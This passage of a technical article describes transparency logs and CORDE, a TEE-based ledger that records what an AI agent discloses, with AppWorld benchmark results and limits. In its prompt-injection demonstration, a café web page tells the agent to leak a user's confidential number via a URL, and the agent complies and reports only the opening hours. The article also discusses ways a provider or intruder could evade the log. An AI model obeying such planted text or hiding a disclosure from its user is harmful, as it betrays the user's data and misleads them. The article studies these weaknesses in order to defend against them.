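If the service added an entry at 10:00 on Thursday, the receipt shows that the record existed by then. The refund it describes could have happened on Monday or not at all. Birkholz and colleagues warn that entries may not appear in the order in which issuers signed them, and that registration proves only that an issuer produced a statement, not that the statement is accurate. The log gives only the latest possible time of signing, although a nonce from the bank can give the earliest.

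Issuers can also choose what to submit. A supplier could register 1,000 routine refunds and omit the one that broke the limit, and the log would still pass every audit. There are three main ways to make such omissions harder:

| Method | What it catches or prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counter in each record | A gap between records that the bank holds | Records after the last one shown, and records from other machines |
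| Program that must log before it acts | Unlogged actions by that program | Other programs, and any route around the logging code |
| Client that refuses unlogged evidence | Unlogged software or orders that the client would have to accept | Events that need nobody's acceptance |

A counter takes the least work to implement but gives the weakest protection. It can reveal a gap in the records, but if the supplier withholds everything after record 1,000, the series still looks complete to the bank. Tsyrulnikov does not treat a gap as a reason to reject a receipt.

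A contract requiring a supplier to log every refund is hard to enforce on its own, because the bank needs some other way to discover unlogged refunds. Measured code can enforce the requirement by waiting for a receipt from the log before it pays a refund. This covers every refund that passes through that code, but not refunds paid by a second server running different code.

The bank can set its payment system to reject any refund order that lacks a receipt and a signature from an attested key. The supplier then gains nothing from the second, unlogged server, because that server cannot move money. Certificate logs work the same way, since issuers have to log their certificates if browsers refuse unlogged ones. Birkholz and colleagues likewise advise relying parties not to accept a statement if they can't find a receipt for it from a service they trust.

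Refusal works for a refund because the payment system has to carry it out. A program that holds a customer's message can copy it to an outside server without anyone's cooperation, so no client can refuse the copy. The program must instead be prevented from sending the message without leaving a record.

### CORDE: declare before disclosing

In November 2026, Shiina and colleagues at the company Acompany published CORDE, a system that attempts this. They note that an AI agent cannot keep everything inside a TEE, because it may need to search the web or call another company's service, and the provider may need some information to investigate misuse and faults. CORDE follows a rule they call "confine or declare", under which a user's data stays in the protected machine unless the system has first recorded the exact content, the recipient and the stated reason in a log that the user can read.

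The agent and its language model run in one TEE, and the ledger runs in another. A web search takes these steps:

1. Before sending a prompt, the user's software checks the agent's quote. It also checks which ledger the agent uses, identified by the ledger's measurement and public key.
2. The agent prepares a search query and submits a declaration to the ledger.
3. The ledger commits the declaration and confirms that it has done so.
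4. The agent sends the query. If the confirmation never arrives, it sends nothing.
5. The user later requests the records with a fresh nonce. The ledger signs the nonce and the number of the user's latest declaration, and the user's software checks that it has every record from 1 up to that number.

The signed total in step 5 corrects the main weakness of an ordinary counter, since the provider cannot quietly drop the most recent records.

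The ledger's public key prevents a split view. Without it, the provider could run two ledgers with the same approved software, and both would pass attestation. The agent would write its declarations to one, and the user would read the other, which would be empty. In CORDE, each ledger creates its own key pair inside the TEE, and the agent stays tied to one public key for as long as it runs. A user who confirms that the key is the same in steps 1 and 5 is reading the log that the agent writes to.

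A different copy of the agent could have gotten around this by decrypting saved conversations while the user was offline. To prevent that, the ledger holds the decryption key and releases it only to agents that have the approved measurement and are tied to that ledger.

Inside the agent, a Rust library marks each piece of data with the user it came from. Functions that send data out accept only values that the ledger has confirmed, and each confirmed value can be used only once. A separate checker analyses the code that handles users' data for hidden ways the data could get out, such as being written to a file.

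Shiina and colleagues demonstrate CORDE with a prompt injection. A user gives the agent a confidential reference number, tells it not to share the number, and later asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains an instruction to put the number in a web address and open it. The agent does so, then reports only the opening hours. CORDE does not prevent the leak, but the user can find the number in the declaration. The declaration gives the "reason" only as "execute the model-selected external tool", so the useful evidence is the content and the recipient.

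### Results on AppWorld

The main test used AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks with CORDE and 723 without it, using the model Qwen3-32B on an Nvidia H100 in confidential mode:

| | Without CORDE | With CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 s | 154.34 s |
| Tasks completed correctly | 96 | 96 |
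| Tool calls per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |

CORDE added 0.44 per cent to the average time. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds, which added up to 0.8 seconds per task. The percentage is small partly because the model was slow. If a faster model made the same calls in a tenth of the time, the declarations would add about 5 per cent.

All 13,402 tool requests that arrived at the receiving server matched declarations one to one, including their arguments, which is good evidence that the normal route works as designed. When Shiina and colleagues made the ledger fail, the agent sent nothing. They also altered, removed and replayed records, and the reading software rejected these changes. They do not present these tests as a formal proof.

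A ledger running on three machines handled about 877 declarations a second. That would support roughly 7,300 tasks at once if each produced declarations at the same rate as the AppWorld tasks. A provider with more traffic could run several ledgers, because each user needs a complete view only of their own records.

### How far CORDE's assumptions hold

Shiina and colleagues assume that the provider will not cheat in ways that users could detect. For example, a provider could declare encrypted text that only it can read, but they expect it not to because the declaration would remain as evidence. The assumption is plausible for a company with a reputation to protect, but less so for one that is failing or acting under a government order.

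Such a provider could also blame missing records on a crash. If too many of the ledger's machines crash, the ledger loses its keys, and CORDE has no way to recover the old log. A new ledger has a new key, so users who ask for their old records get an error. They may be unable to tell whether the ledger was lost by accident or the provider destroyed it to hide a disclosure. CORDE is designed to stop users from accepting an incomplete log as complete, but it does not guarantee that they will have a log at all. Shiina and colleagues suggest adding personal copies of the records in the future.

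CORDE relies on trusted hardware where other logs use witnesses. An attacker who extracted attestation keys or read protected memory, as researchers did in the attacks of 2025 and 2026, could impersonate the agent, the ledger or both. The prototype runs on AMD SEV-SNP, and the provider may be the same company that operates the machines. Outside witnesses who signed the ledger's roots could still expose a rollback if the ledger's TEE failed, but they could not reveal data that a compromised agent had sent without declaring it.

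The code also needs human review. The automatic checker examined the agent's main loop and the libraries it calls, but not the login system, the functions that connect the agent to the outside world, or vLLM, the program that runs the model. Shiina and colleagues trust vLLM not to communicate outside the service, but NEAR AI's intruder took over a program of the same kind. An intruder who took over vLLM in this service might be able to send prompts out without declaring them.

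Finally, the log exposes misuse only if somebody reads it. At the AppWorld rate, a person who gave an agent ten tasks a day would accumulate about 185 declarations daily, one of which would be the café leak. Suppose one user in 100 checks. If a provider misused the data of 100 random users, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them checked, compared with 1 per cent if it targeted a single user. The provider could probably reduce that chance further, because it runs the ledger's machines and may be able to see which users never ask for their records.
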